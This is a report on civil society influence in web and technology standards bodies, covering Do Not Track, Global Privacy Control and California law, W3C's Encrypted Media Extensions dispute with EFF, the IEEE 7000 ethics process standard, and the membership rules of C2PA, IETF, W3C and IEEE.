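The Digital Advertising Alliance, the American industry's self-regulatory body, left the group in September 2013, as did Peter Swire, a co-chair. W3C's chief executive promised to continue "with renewed momentum", according to a news report that Consumer Watchdog reposted as *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*, but Swire was among those who doubted the effort would work. In a poll of the group soon afterwards, advocates and advertisers wanted to end the talks, while Microsoft wanted to continue. Consumer Watchdog also reported that Brookman and Matthias Schunter of Intel, another co-chair, preferred to finish a basic tool first and return to the harder questions later.

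W3C took both documents as far as Candidate Recommendation. In January 2017 it gave the group a new charter focused on the Do Not Track signal and European privacy law, and the group dropped its plan to prescribe how sites should respect a user's preference. The group closed in January 2019 and republished both texts as non-binding Notes. W3C's stated reason was that too few companies had deployed the signal's extensions and that neither browser makers nor sites planned to.

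Participants disagreed about whom to blame. A draft of the closing notice said that too few W3C members were willing to implement the standard. In a message to the group's list, Wendy Seltzer of W3C's staff attributed the problem to too few willing sites. Baycloud, a company whose founder had contributed to the compliance text, blamed both sides in *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand*. It said that browser makers had done very little to build the part that records a user's consent, and that the advertising industry had refused to respect the signal.

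The privacy researcher Arvind Narayanan, who took part in the work, gave a simpler explanation, quoted by Secure Privacy, a vendor of consent software. He thought the effort could have succeeded only if failing to agree had been worse for the advertising industry than agreeing, and it wasn't. The Federal Trade Commission supported Do Not Track but had no power to enforce it. California passed a law in 2013, but it only required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, so a site could comply by saying that it did not respond.

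Privacy advocates got binding language into a draft of the Do Not Track standard, which is more than most privacy reviewers manage. But no large advertising company was willing to comply, and the advocates had nothing to offer one in return.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) looks almost identical to Do Not Track. A browser sends "Sec-GPC: 1" with each request, and a script on the page can read the same value. Some of the same people have worked on both. W3C's working draft *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) lists Brookman, now at Consumer Reports, among its editors. Nick Doty, who edited the Do Not Track compliance text, co-chairs the Privacy Working Group, which publishes the draft.

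Global Privacy Control (GPC) differs from Do Not Track mainly in that a site's duties come from law. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave residents a right to stop businesses selling their personal information. In August 2020 the state's attorney general adopted rules that let people exercise the right through an automatic signal, and technologists launched GPC that October. In January 2021 the attorney general said that GPC met the rules, according to a chronology in *Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS) Rulemaking Recommendations* by Kim and Grenda (2026), two of the privacy regulator's staff.

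The California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026) sets out what businesses must now do when they receive such a signal. Within 15 business days, a business must stop selling or sharing data tied to that browser, to any profile linked to it (even one under a pseudonym), and to the customer if she is logged in. It must also show visitors whether it has processed the signal.

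| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the user asks | Do not track me across sites | Do not sell or share my data |
| Who defines the site's duties | A W3C working group | State law and regulators |
| Cost of ignoring it | None | Penalties of $1.1 million to $2.75 million in the known settlements |
| Furthest stage at W3C | Candidate Recommendation | Working Draft |
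| Browser support | All the major browsers by late 2012 | Built into Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo; arriving in Edge, Chrome and Safari in late 2026 |

As the last two rows show, Do Not Track got further through W3C's process and had far better browser support, but companies ignored it anyway.

The California authorities have brought five main cases involving GPC, and the trade publication PPC Land's *Explaining GPC* lists the amounts paid. The cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022. The health publisher Healthline paid $1.55 million in July 2025, after investigators opted out through a banner, a link and GPC but still found 118 advertising cookies. The retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million that September, and the cases against Disney and the youth sports company PlayOn followed in early 2026. These cases also involved other failures, so the companies did not pay these amounts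 for ignoring the signal alone. The regulator counts at least a dozen states that require businesses to honour such signals.

People are using GPC. W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), the record of the TAG's design review, includes Amazon's report of about 349.5 million opt-out requests in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC already on. One person can account for many of these requests. More than 385,000 sites also publish a file declaring support for GPC. PPC Land notes that the file shows a site is aware of the signal but does not prove that it complies.

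Compliance is poor. In March 2026 the auditing company webXray visited 7,634 popular sites from a California address with GPC switched on, and 55% of them still set advertising cookies. *Google, Meta, Microsoft systems fail to honor opt-out signals, audit says* (Dinzeo, 2026) puts the total at more than 124,000 cookies. A cookie isn't proof of an unlawful sale, and Google, for one, says it switches to non-personalised advertising when it receives the signal in the relevant states. Even so, many sites seem to be accepting the risk of a penalty. In slides for the regulator's August 2026 session, Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) cite a measurement in which GPC reduced one kind of hard-to-remove tracking cookie by 30% on average, a real but modest effect for a legal right.

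### How much the law explains

Browser support gives the best evidence, because for years after 2021 California required sites to honour the Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal but did not require browsers to offer it. Browsers with built-in support had less than 10% of the desktop market when the state's privacy regulator first backed requiring it, according to Inside Privacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Votes to Advance Legislation*. In January 2023 a volunteer who had been adding GPC to Chrome's underlying code ran out of time. In *Proposal of web facing feature about Sec-GPC implementation* (Chivukula and Yasskin, 2023), Jeffrey Yasskin of Google invited others to take over the work but said Chrome was "still undecided".

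California's governor signed the Opt Me Out Act in October 2025, over the opposition of technology businesses. It requires browser developers to offer an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. Within three months of the signing, a developer had proposed, in *Intent to Prototype* (Czarnecki, 2026), building Global Privacy Control (GPC) into Chrome's code. *Lepiej późno niż wcale?* (Marteklas, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 Google was testing a GPC switch in an experimental version of Chrome, and Microsoft had begun releasing one in Edge, starting with users in the United States. Apple added a switch to a test version of Safari in November. Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, found that it worked but was tucked away under the Advanced tab.

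The law also affects where browsers offer the setting. Experts told The Markup for *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) that limiting the setting to Californians would be burdensome, so browser makers would probably offer it nationwide. Google seems willing to take on part of that burden, since its setting will probably appear only where the law requires one, according to *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required* (Cubbins, 2026).

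Comparing GPC with Do Not Track doesn't isolate the effect of the law. GPC is a narrower request, since a site can still use its own data about its own visitors, and it arrived when the public knew more about tracking. Mozilla and Brave also supported it without any mandate. But the order of events is hard to explain without the law, and the TAG's reviewers reached a similar view. When one asked how GPC differed from Do Not Track, another replied that GPC "has a law that it is directly attached to".

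The law also spared W3C the argument that had defeated the earlier group. Legislators have defined selling and sharing, so GPC's editors don't need advertisers to agree on what counts as tracking. The argument has moved to Sacramento, where the regulator received 43 written comments, totaling 376 pages, on GPC and on obstacles to opting out. Like the Do Not Track group, commenters raised questions about profiles without names and signals that conflict with a site's own settings, but the regulator can decide these questions without consensus. In August 2026 it voted unanimously to begin writing rules that would name GPC as a valid signal, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

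Because the signal depends on statute, it is weak where no law backs it. The TAG closed its review in October as "satisfied, but with concerns". Its main concern was that the design refers to American laws and provides no way to add others. The European Commission had proposed a clause to make such signals enforceable, but the EU Council dropped it from its position in June 2026, which leaves the European Parliament as the remaining route to enforcement there.

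### Encrypted Media Extensions and the proposed covenant

The law favoured the companies in the dispute over copy protection. Film studios and streaming services use digital rights management (DRM), software that locks a video so that viewers can only watch it on the seller's terms. Browsers used to need plug-ins for this. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which W3C took on in 2013, gives web pages a standard way to communicate with a "content decryption module", a closed piece of software that comes with the browser. The page passes the module a licence from the video service, and the module unlocks the video. W3C standardised the communication between the page and the module, which remained its maker's property.

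The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation and W3C member, objected to DRM in general, but its most specific complaint was about lawsuits. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act in the United States, like similar laws elsewhere, restricts breaking a digital lock even when doing so infringes no copyright. A researcher who takes apart a decryption module to look for security holes could be sued. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) quotes EFF's warning that W3C was giving browsers a "legally unauditable attack-surface". Archivists faced the same legal risk, as did developers whose software alters locked films for disabled viewers, for example by adding captions automatically or warning of flashes that might trigger a seizure.

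EFF first filed a formal objection. According to its resignation letter, EFF then offered a compromise when W3C's leaders and largest members would not give up the project. EFF would drop its opposition to EME if members promised not to use anti-circumvention law against people over EME, unless those people had also broken some other law, such as copyright. This covenant would have treated the right to sue over a digital lock much as W3C's royalty-free licensing rule already treated patents.

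This proposal was clever because it required no changes to the code and let the studios keep their copy protection and sue pirates. It asked them to give up only lawsuits against people who had done nothing wrong besides bypassing that protection, but the studios refused.

Like EFF, the Ethereum Foundation (2017), which supports the Ethereum blockchain, filed a formal objection. Its April 2017 filing argued that EME inhibits the open web and is at odds with W3C's mission. On 6 July 2017 W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, overruled dozens of objections and approved publication. The Director ruled on objections then; a Council does now. Doctorow (2017), writing for EFF that day, complained that the standard had no safeguards for accessibility, security research or competition.

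According to its letter, EFF appealed on the ground that W3C had never put the covenant itself to the membership. It was the first appeal in W3C's history. In the vote that followed, 58.4% of participating members supported publication and the rest opposed it or abstained, according to a passage by Doctorow reproduced in *EFF Resigns From W3C* (2017). W3C published EME as a Recommendation on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

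Two years later, a single formal objection from Google held up the privacy group's charter until W3C revised it, whereas dozens of objections to EME had failed to get any safeguards added. The official procedure was the same in both cases, and W3C could have overruled Google too. But W3C relies on Google, unlike EFF, to implement its standards.

### W3C's defence

Berners-Lee mainly argued that people would watch encrypted video anyway, and that it was "safer in the browser" than in a downloaded app. W3C also claimed better security, accessibility and ease of use, according to MacSurfer's *EFF resigns from W3C in wake of EME DRM standardisation*.

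The prediction that EME would ship regardless was sound. Netflix and Amazon were already using it, as Digital Digest's *EFF Resigns from W3C Over DRM Row* (2017) noted, and browsers would have kept it even if W3C had refused. That is a good argument against rejecting EME outright, but a poor one against the covenant, which would have left EME in place. W3C's leaders said they didn't believe the DRM companies would compromise on the covenant, and they may have been right. But those companies had spent four years in W3C's process when they could have gone on without it, which suggests that they wanted something from it. According to EFF's letter, W3C could offer its patent pool, staff and moral authority. W3C never made these conditional on a compromise, so it never found out what the companies would have conceded for them.

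W3C's safety argument is also partly right. A browser can isolate a decryption module and limit what it learns about the user, which is harder with a separate app. But the module is closed software, so its safety depends on outsiders being free to examine it and publish what they find. The covenant would have protected those outsiders, which would have strengthened W3C's argument.

A common version saves video sites work because they can write one set of commands for every browser. It helps the maker of a new browser less, who still needs a decryption module that the studios trust and normally has to license it from a company that owns one, often a competitor.

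It is difficult to say how much harm has followed. An absence of famous lawsuits would prove little, because there is no record of the research projects abandoned on a lawyer's advice or the captioning tools nobody wrote. The vote did at least make W3C's members record a position within the organisation, though their individual ballots were kept from the public. EFF could force that vote because it was a member, and it gave up the power to force another when it resigned.

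## IEEE: an ethics process published as a standard

EFF left W3C after failing to attach one promise to a standard that other members wanted. At IEEE, people concerned about harm mostly avoided such fights. They wrote their own standards, which any organisation may use when it designs a product, rather than setting out to review the specifications for Wi-Fi or other IEEE technologies.

### A programme that wrote new standards

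IEEE's ethics programme began in 2016, and its best-known early product was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report on AI and other autonomous systems. More than 100 experts contributed to the first version. IEEE published a revision in 2019 that named four conditions for trusting such systems: effectiveness, competence, accountability and transparency. According to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), a survey of the field, the work was aimed more at researchers than at industry. It contained principles but no requirements that a company could claim to meet.

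The programme also started a family of standards numbered from 7000. IEEE 7000 describes how to deal with ethical concerns while designing any kind of system. Others cover narrower subjects, such as the transparency of autonomous systems (7001), the handling of personal data (7002) and algorithmic bias (7003).

There is no sign that this work altered an existing IEEE technical standard. IEEE (2021) lists only two outputs from the group behind IEEE 7000, the standard itself and its international edition, and no current projects. The standard may have had influence that such a list would not show, for example if an engineer on another committee read it and dropped a bad idea. But IEEE's ethics programme had no equivalent of W3C's horizontal review, which normally leaves a record of reviewers' issues and the resulting edits.

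### Five years of drafting

IEEE approved the 7000 project in June 2016. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU Vienna), co-initiated it, served as vice-chair and wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017, starting from her textbook. She has written most of the published history, including *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022) in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. By her count, 154 experts took part at some point, 34 of them as working group members. The participants were volunteers and included engineers, philosophers, theologians and consultants.

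Early on, the group decided not to write a standard mainly about AI because that would have narrowed its purpose. Four subgroups then worked on the order of the steps, the control of data shared between companies, risk-based design and the ethical foundations. Members argued about what "design" meant, whether an ethical system could tolerate any faults, and how a company's pursuit of profit could fit with ethics at all.

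Researchers tried out the 2018 draft in case studies. The group then spent two years revising it, answering more than a thousand comments from three ballots. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, count four commenting periods between 2017 and 2020, presumably including an informal one. In the final ballot 77 people voted, 93% in favour, and IEEE approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021.

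The effect of the comments is much harder to trace, because Spiekermann's history lists the subjects of debate but does not match comments to edits. One visible change is that the group chose the term "value demonstrator" over her "value quality" for a concrete aspect of a value. The group may also have softened a requirement about local culture. In a 2020 article, Spiekermann and Winkler said a design team must add a question from the ethical tradition of the region where the system would operate. In 2022 they described the final standard as encouraging such a question. But the 2020 article set out their own method, so the requirement may never have been in a draft.

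ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, adopted IEEE's ethics process standard in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. They used a fast-track procedure for standards that a partner body has already finished, and ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) reprints the IEEE text. Adoption gave the standard international standing, and IEEE need not review it before 2031, so the text will probably last. Adoption does not show whether products improved.

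### The process, step by step

Spiekermann calls the method "value-based engineering". The most detailed worked example is a telemedicine start-up, one of four case studies her team ran while IEEE was still drafting the standard. The start-up planned to let patients talk by video to a general practitioner, who would refer them to a specialist whom other doctors rated highly.

During context exploration, the company describes what the system will do, which data it will move and which outside services it will rely on. It then lists everyone the system could affect, including people who will never use it. The start-up's list had 20 kinds of stakeholder, among them students who might want a sick note on an exam day, old people without internet access and young doctors who had no reputation yet. The start-up also had to consider its suppliers, because a careless cloud company could expose patients'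 records even if the start-up's own systems were well protected.

**Eliciting values.** Stakeholder representatives answer three questions, each taken from an ethical theory:

- What good and bad consequences could the system have if many people used it? (utilitarianism)
- What would long use do to the character of the people it affects? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the values at stake are so important that people would want everyone to uphold them? (duty ethics)

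The start-up's business plan had listed 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The exercise produced 214 possible harms and 253 possible benefits. The question about consequences produced the most ideas, but the question about character produced the most original ones, for example that doctors who rated each other might become competitive and dishonest, and that patients might learn to lie to a doctor on a screen.

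A specialist in values, whom IEEE 7000 calls a Value Lead, then sorts the answers. In this case, reducing them to 14 core values took several days. The researchers mainly counted how often each value came up, although they warn that counting can miss a vital point that only one person raises.

Senior managers rank the core values with stakeholder representatives, using seven criteria. These include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether it treats people merely as a means, and whether the leaders can take personal responsibility for the ranking. The company must also respect the law and human rights agreements. Spiekermann and Winkler want this step to lead some companies to abandon a product.

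The researchers advised the start-up to put knowledge first and build a network in which doctors helped each other with difficult cases. The chief executive put equality first instead and chose a help desk that would refer any patient, insured or not, to a good specialist.

**Defining requirements.** The team turns each aspect of a core value into an "ethical value requirement", which may be technical or organisational. If equality comes first, for instance, the screen might hide a patient's insurance status from the doctor. The company also has to find specialists willing to treat poor patients at a price they can afford, which is an organisational requirement.

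In risk-based design, engineers ask what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement and add a control against each realistic threat. Where people's health or legal rights are at stake, they analyse the possible damage in more depth and record the remaining risk.

For transparency management, the company keeps a numbered "value register" that links each core value to its requirements and controls. In Spiekermann and Winkler's version, the register also records who took part, who disagreed and who signed off. After launch, the team adds any unexpected harms to the register and repeats the steps.

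### Privacy, from a worry to a test

In the telemedicine case, stakeholders talked about controlling their health data, keeping it secure and staying anonymous to the doctor. The specialist recognised all three as aspects of privacy. Because stakeholders rarely think of everything, the team compared their list with the EU's data protection law and added items such as the right to move one's data elsewhere.

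Informed consent, another aspect of privacy, shows how the chain continues. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) gives a requirement for it, and their earlier article describes a common way companies defeat it. They do not extend this example to a control or a measurable threshold, so the last two rows below are invented illustrations.

| Link in the chain | Result |
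| --- | --- |
| Core value | Privacy |
| Aspect of the value | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | A patient can consent easily, using information that is instantly accessible and that a layperson can understand |
| Threat | A form covers half the screen until the patient agrees |
| Control | "Refuse" and "agree" are the same size, and either one closes the form |
| Threshold | In a trial, at least nine patients in ten can say who will see their data |

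Without the last row, the company could declare its own form easy to understand and nobody could prove otherwise. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend thresholds for this reason, and note that many European companies do badly at meeting even the legal minimum for consent. But the company's own team sets the threshold, so another start-up could settle for five patients in ten and still have followed the process.

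### Standards for a process and standards for a product

IEEE 7000 is a process standard, as are the standards for managing AI inside a company. It describes how an organisation should work, so an assessor mostly checks whether the organisation took the steps and kept the records. A tester can check compliance with a product standard by examining the finished product. If one required a messaging app to remove location data from photos, for example, the tester could send a photo and check whether the data was gone.

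Two companies can therefore follow IEEE 7000 and build very different products. The telemedicine start-up could have complied with either the doctors' network, which would have stored and shared a lot of patient data, or the help desk, which would have kept very little. IEEE 7000's introductory text states that the standard gives no "specific guidance on the design of algorithms" to apply values such as fairness and privacy (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022).

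This openness is an advantage because the group could not have foreseen every product or harm. Spiekermann and Winkler also think that ready-made lists of values distract designers. They describe two groups of students who assessed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. The group that had read a list of principles named privacy as the main issue. The group that visited the shop and talked to customers found that the customers cared most about getting help quickly and would share their location to get it. C2PA's harms modelling starts from a list of harm types, so it may be open to the same criticism.

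But the example also shows why lists exist, since customers who want help today may not think about what a retailer could do with data about their movements next year. Spiekermann and Winkler rely on the ranking step to correct this, because the company must consider the law at that step and would have to move privacy up. This correction would be less effective where the law is weak.

The binding text also requires less than descriptions of the method suggest. Spiekermann and Winkler write that a company must meet five organisational conditions, including openness to a wide group of stakeholders and enough time and money for the work. These conditions appear in the introduction, which is explicitly not part of the standard. IEEE says there only that they make the standard easier to apply.

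Winkler (2023) explains in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* that a company can also claim full conformance by achieving the outcomes of each process, without carrying out every listed task. This would be a strong test if the outcomes were about harm, but the one Winkler quotes is that the company has identified its stakeholders and chosen their representatives.

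### Who has used it

Most of the evidence comes from people who wrote the standard or sell services based on it.

In 2021, Spiekermann interviewed the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform for young people in Africa. He thought the method would bring an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, and said he would definitely use it again. His favourable view counts for something, but he was estimating the change in design work and gave no figure for how much better off young people were. *Value based engineering*, a seminar abstract, describes applying IEEE's new standard to an AI system for finding talent in Africa, possibly the same project. The talk covered the work up to the ethical requirements but not the design phase.

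Spiekermann and Winkler also report that three case studies found about ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development methods. They attribute at least some of the telemedicine ideas to innovation management students, who found 54 distinct harms and 63 benefits. A longer list is useful to a designer, but almost any group that spends hours answering extra questions will produce one. The tenfold figure doesn't show how many of the harms were likely or how many the companies prevented.

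The telemedicine case is more informative because it partly failed. The chief executive rejected the researchers' main recommendation, and the researchers later concluded that managers are less willing to change course once they have decided on a product's business purpose.

msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy, is using IEEE 7000 outside the university. Its client, Austria's largest private education provider, is getting a new system for running its business, with an AI assistant. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, the consultancy's Svenja Schröder says that workshops helped to find risks early and build trust with the client's works council, which represents its employees. That matters, because employees have to live with such software and seldom get a say in its design. But the interview contains no list of features that the workshops changed and no results from users, since the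 companies were still developing the system. The consultancy also has a commercial interest in the method.

*How to Turn Ethical Values Into System Requirements* (Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann, 2025), published in the magazine *IEEE Software*, presents interviews about how the standard came about and how businesses first adopted it. Interviews are useful for learning what adopters found difficult, but they can't establish whether the adopters' products did less harm. Bohr may not be a complete outsider, since the working group's members included a Barbara Bohr, presumably the same person.

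Researchers have also used the method to diagnose a system rather than build one. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applied it to conversations with a career-counselling chatbot to identify which values mattered and how the chatbot undermined them. The paper cites earlier work on smart toys, food-delivery apps and telemedicine, all of which Spiekermann co-wrote.

Certification figures are available for people but not for products. According to WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design*, the national standards body, Austrian Standards, certified 43 professionals in the first nine months of a scheme for "ambassadors" of the method. The university has also trained more than 250 students. The paper also reports that the City of Vienna has included the standard in its strategy and that BMW has tested it successfully, though it gives no details of the test. Certificates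 show that people know the method, but their employers may never use it.

### Nobody has run the comparison

An obvious way to test IEEE 7000 would be to have similar teams build the same system, some with the standard and some without, and compare the harm. Winkler wrote in 2023 that nobody had developed the same software in parallel under different frameworks of this kind, and none of the later accounts describes such a test. It would be expensive, and researchers could hardly make the teams equal in skill and motivation.

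He ran a simpler study for his doctoral thesis. He gave 293 people, mostly students, one of five instructions for listing what a navigation app must always take into account. One group had to think in terms of goals, one in terms of needs, one in terms of user requirements, and two in terms of values, with one of those two using the idea of value behind IEEE 7000. He and a second coder turned the answers into 89 requirements, and another 162 people rated how these would affect individuals, society, the economy, the environment and the app's own long-term use.

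Raters did not judge requirements based on the IEEE definition of values to be better on any of the five measures. The only significant difference was that requirements based on the other definition of values scored slightly lower on the economy than user requirements did. Winkler calls the results inconclusive. Participants spent about five minutes on the task and did not use the three ethical questions, so he tested only the definition, not the whole process. He concluded that changing the vocabulary achieves little by itself. He had been a member of the working group and Spiekermann examined the thesis, so neither had a reason to prefer this result.

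He also found no published method for using IEEE 7000 in agile development, in which teams write and release software in short cycles with little written planning. Many software companies work this way, so the lack of a method may limit adoption as much as doubts about ethics do.

### Following the steps without reducing harm

The main criticism is that a company can follow a process standard, holding the workshops and filling in the register, and still release a product that is no safer. The same problem arose earlier with internet standards, whose authors could satisfy the rule on security sections with a stock phrase.

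*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) describes the IEEE 7000 series as voluntary and "highly developer-centric", so that ethical thinking happens mostly among the people designing the system. *Implementing AI Ethics* (2023) draws on earlier research in which product teams rarely took ethical requirements to senior managers unless the law was involved. For senior managers, ethics then risks becoming a matter of publicity and occasional emergencies.

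Spiekermann and Winkler had anticipated much of this. Their method requires senior managers to rank the values and publicly endorse the result, to keep them from leaving ethics to the developers. The register lets an auditor trace a decision to the person who made it. They accept that companies may do as little as possible, and propose that companies agree minimum thresholds with stakeholders in advance. They also expect the time that the process sets aside to help engineers who already want to do better but currently lack the time.

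This is a good reply for honest companies, since a manager who has signed a public statement that patient privacy comes third will find it awkward to sell the data. For a company that wants only to appear ethical, the reply depends on an outsider reading the register and being able to act on it. Because IEEE 7000 is voluntary and the Austrian scheme certifies people, that outsider would usually have to be a regulator or a demanding customer. Involving senior managers also has limits. In the telemedicine case, the chief executive took part fully and then overruled the advice, as the method allows.

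Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge that a company applying the method to an existing product has to be ready to invest heavily and may have to give up suppliers that won't open their systems to inspection. Investors would have to pay for this, and Spiekermann and Winkler doubt that all of them will.

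## How civil society organisations gain influence in standards bodies

Civil society organisations that want to change somebody else's standard must fund years of work that earns them nothing. The volunteers who wrote IEEE 7000 were also unpaid, although companies pay for the design work it calls for. How much influence the organisations gain depends partly on the standards body's membership rules.

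### Formal rights

W3C varies its membership fees by country, revenue and type of organisation. In April 2026, according to W3C's *Membership Fees*, an American non-profit paid $7,900 a year, a small Indian company $1,905 and a large French company €59,500. Anyone can join W3C's community groups for free. IEEE's process is formally open, but taking part often requires paying membership fees, according to ITU's comparison of standards bodies, *Human rights in standards development organizations and other relevant organizations* (2025). C2PA's rules are in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), a set of contracts that gives the consortium its legal form.

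| | C2PA | IETF | W3C | IEEE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may join | Steering members by invitation, general members by application, contributors freely | Any individual; there is no membership | Organisations that pay; others may comment | Individual experts, on many projects |
| Yearly fee for a non-profit | Contributor $0, general member $5,000, steering member $35,000; the last two also need Linux Foundation membership | None, though meetings cost money | $7,900 in the United States | Membership fees often apply |
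| Who votes | Steering and general members in working groups; steering members alone on final approval | Nobody; chairs judge consensus and the steering group approves | Member organisations, one vote each | Individuals who sign up for the ballot |
| Who picks chairs | The working group | Members of the steering group | W3C staff | Depends on the committee sponsoring the project |
| Who can block | More than a quarter of the active voters | A steering group member, until the authors answer | One objector, until W3C rules | More than a quarter of the ballot |

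Contributors can join C2PA for free, submit drafts and take part in the working groups that the steering committee opens to them, but they cannot vote when a group fails to agree. *Membership*, C2PA's current member list, includes WITNESS among 37 general members, so WITNESS can vote in working groups. It has no seat on the steering committee, which consists of ten companies and the BBC and must approve every specification.

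C2PA defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition", so a single member that keeps objecting can probably force a vote. The proposal then needs the support of three-quarters of the active voters to pass. If all 48 steering and general members sat in one working group, WITNESS would need 12 allies to stop a proposal.

The right to appeal against C2PA steering committee decisions has narrowed. The version of the agreement that the Joint Development Foundation was using in mid-2025 set no limits on who could appeal or on what grounds. Since October 2025, only steering members can appeal, within 30 days and only over procedural errors. Steering members paid $27,000 under the earlier version. In a presentation for prospective members, C2PA (2025) mentions a non-profit tier without a price, and the October contracts don't list one.

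Nobody can buy a vote at the IETF, so a newcomer with a good argument can in principle defeat a large company. But Cath found during fieldwork that abrasive debate and informal networks put many newcomers off.

### Arriving before the rules are fixed

WITNESS has had more influence in C2PA than its formal rights would suggest. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory attribute this to early entry, specialist expertise and resources that were "adequate—though still insufficient". WITNESS had built that expertise over years. Since 2012 it had worked with the Guardian Project on ProofMode, a tool that helps people capture footage others can verify. It had also run workshops in Malaysia, Brazil and South Africa and contributed to a white paper that helped lay the groundwork for the consortium.

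Timing mattered because the founders of such a consortium fill in the governing documents together, and the foundation doesn't accept edits from members who join later. WITNESS used this early stage to help write the Guiding Principles and argue for the harms task force, though it was not one of the six initial steering members (Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic).

Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory warn that others will find this hard to repeat, because few standards bodies offer such an early opening and established ones are slow to change their rules. The dispute over the W3C privacy group's charter supports their warning, since Google alone could delay the charter. Early gains can also be lost, because C2PA's steering committee may adopt a new charter whenever the foundation offers one.

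### Chairs and principles

A chair largely decides what a group discusses, when it moves on and whether it has agreed. WITNESS co-chairs C2PA's harms task force, Justin Brookman co-chaired the Do Not Track group, and Nick Doty is a chair of W3C's Privacy Working Group.

Chairing a group does not help a civil society organisation when someone else makes the decision. C2PA's task force can list a harm, but the technical working group writes the specification. Brookman's group wrote binding text, but the advertisers ignored it. Chairs must also keep a group together, which can put them at odds with their allies. This may have happened when Brookman wanted to continue with Do Not Track and other privacy advocates wanted to stop.

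Civil society organisations can also lose influence when a chair leaves. ITU found that human rights work in standards bodies "depends heavily on individual champions rather than formal procedures", and the IETF's human rights group, now down to one chair, is an example of this risk.

A standards body's written principles can keep shaping its work after the people who argued for them have left. *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, a set of slides by Castellanos Rivadeneira, quotes several of the consortium's principles. Specifications "MUST NOT require identity" of whoever makes a claim about a file, and they must let creators remove sensitive information before sharing. An engineer who proposed requiring names would therefore have to argue against a text that their own employer had endorsed.

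As worded, the identity rule restrains only the people who write the specification, so a film distributor or a government can still demand a name from someone using it. Under another principle, tools SHOULD be accessible to people with limited or expensive internet access. C2PA has been promising guidance for people with older devices since 2021.

### Technical findings and allies who build products

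Researchers who examined the Battery Status API got Firefox fixed and W3C's advice changed without chairing a group or having a vote. Engineers can check such a finding themselves and fix the problem without conceding a political point.

Research findings are less likely to change a standard if nothing has malfunctioned. The Prague hackathon's findings on status code 451 did not change the specification, perhaps because the platforms had used the code much as its text allowed. Researchers also usually need a running product to test, and by then websites may depend on it.

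An ally that makes products can act sooner. In its 2023 report to the UN Human Rights Council, *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies*, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) argues that companies have more leverage in negotiations because they implement the resulting standards. It cites Ericsson, which pressed the mobile network standards body for protection against devices that identify people by their phones. At W3C, reviewers succeeded in getting lists of cameras and microphones hidden partly because browser makers wanted the same thing.

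An alliance with a company fails when the company's interests change or its market share is too small. Mozilla and Brave supported Global Privacy Control for years, but too few people used their browsers. On copy protection, the members whose products mattered most opposed EFF.

At ITU, states may object to a civil society group's membership. Some organisations avoid this obstacle by joining a national delegation, but OHCHR considers that arrangement untenable once the organisation and the state have different goals.

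### Law and publicity

The law can penalise companies that refuse to comply with a standard, as it does for Global Privacy Control but did not for Do Not Track. But this route needs a legislature willing to act, and the law can favour civil society's opponents, as anti-circumvention law did in the copy protection dispute.

Publicity is a quicker but less dependable route to influence. After the Snowden disclosures, the IETF agreed that mass surveillance was an attack. Glazman was counting on bad press to protect W3C's privacy reviewers, which works only if journalists can find out what is happening. Under C2PA's charter, information from meetings is not confidential, yet members may not disclose it publicly without approval. Outsiders who sign an agreement to comment on drafts accept a similar restriction. An organisation that joins C2PA therefore gives up some of its ability to warn the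 public about a feature while it can still be changed.

Civil society organisations have also sought influence through the United Nations. The consultation behind OHCHR's 2023 report began with a session that OHCHR and the Center for Democracy & Technology held in Addis Ababa in 2022, according to *UN report calls for new era for digital governance*, an IETF blog post by an employee of the centre. The Internet Architecture Board also sent a submission. Advocates thus got OHCHR to endorse points they had been making within the IETF for years, though standards bodies remain free to ignore the endorsement.

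### Money, travel and staff time

OHCHR lists cost as one of the main barriers to taking part. In 2023, ITU charged most companies from richer countries 31,800 Swiss francs a year. Universities and small companies from those countries paid 3,975 francs, and those from developing countries paid half that. OHCHR's report says meetings can take up many weeks a year, but doesn't estimate the cost of travelling to them.

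An American non-profit that joined W3C and became a general member of C2PA would pay $12,900 a year at the published rates, plus whatever the Linux Foundation charges. A large digital rights organisation could afford this, but a small group in Nairobi or Bogotá, where WITNESS held two of its consultations, would probably have to choose between these fees and more urgent spending.

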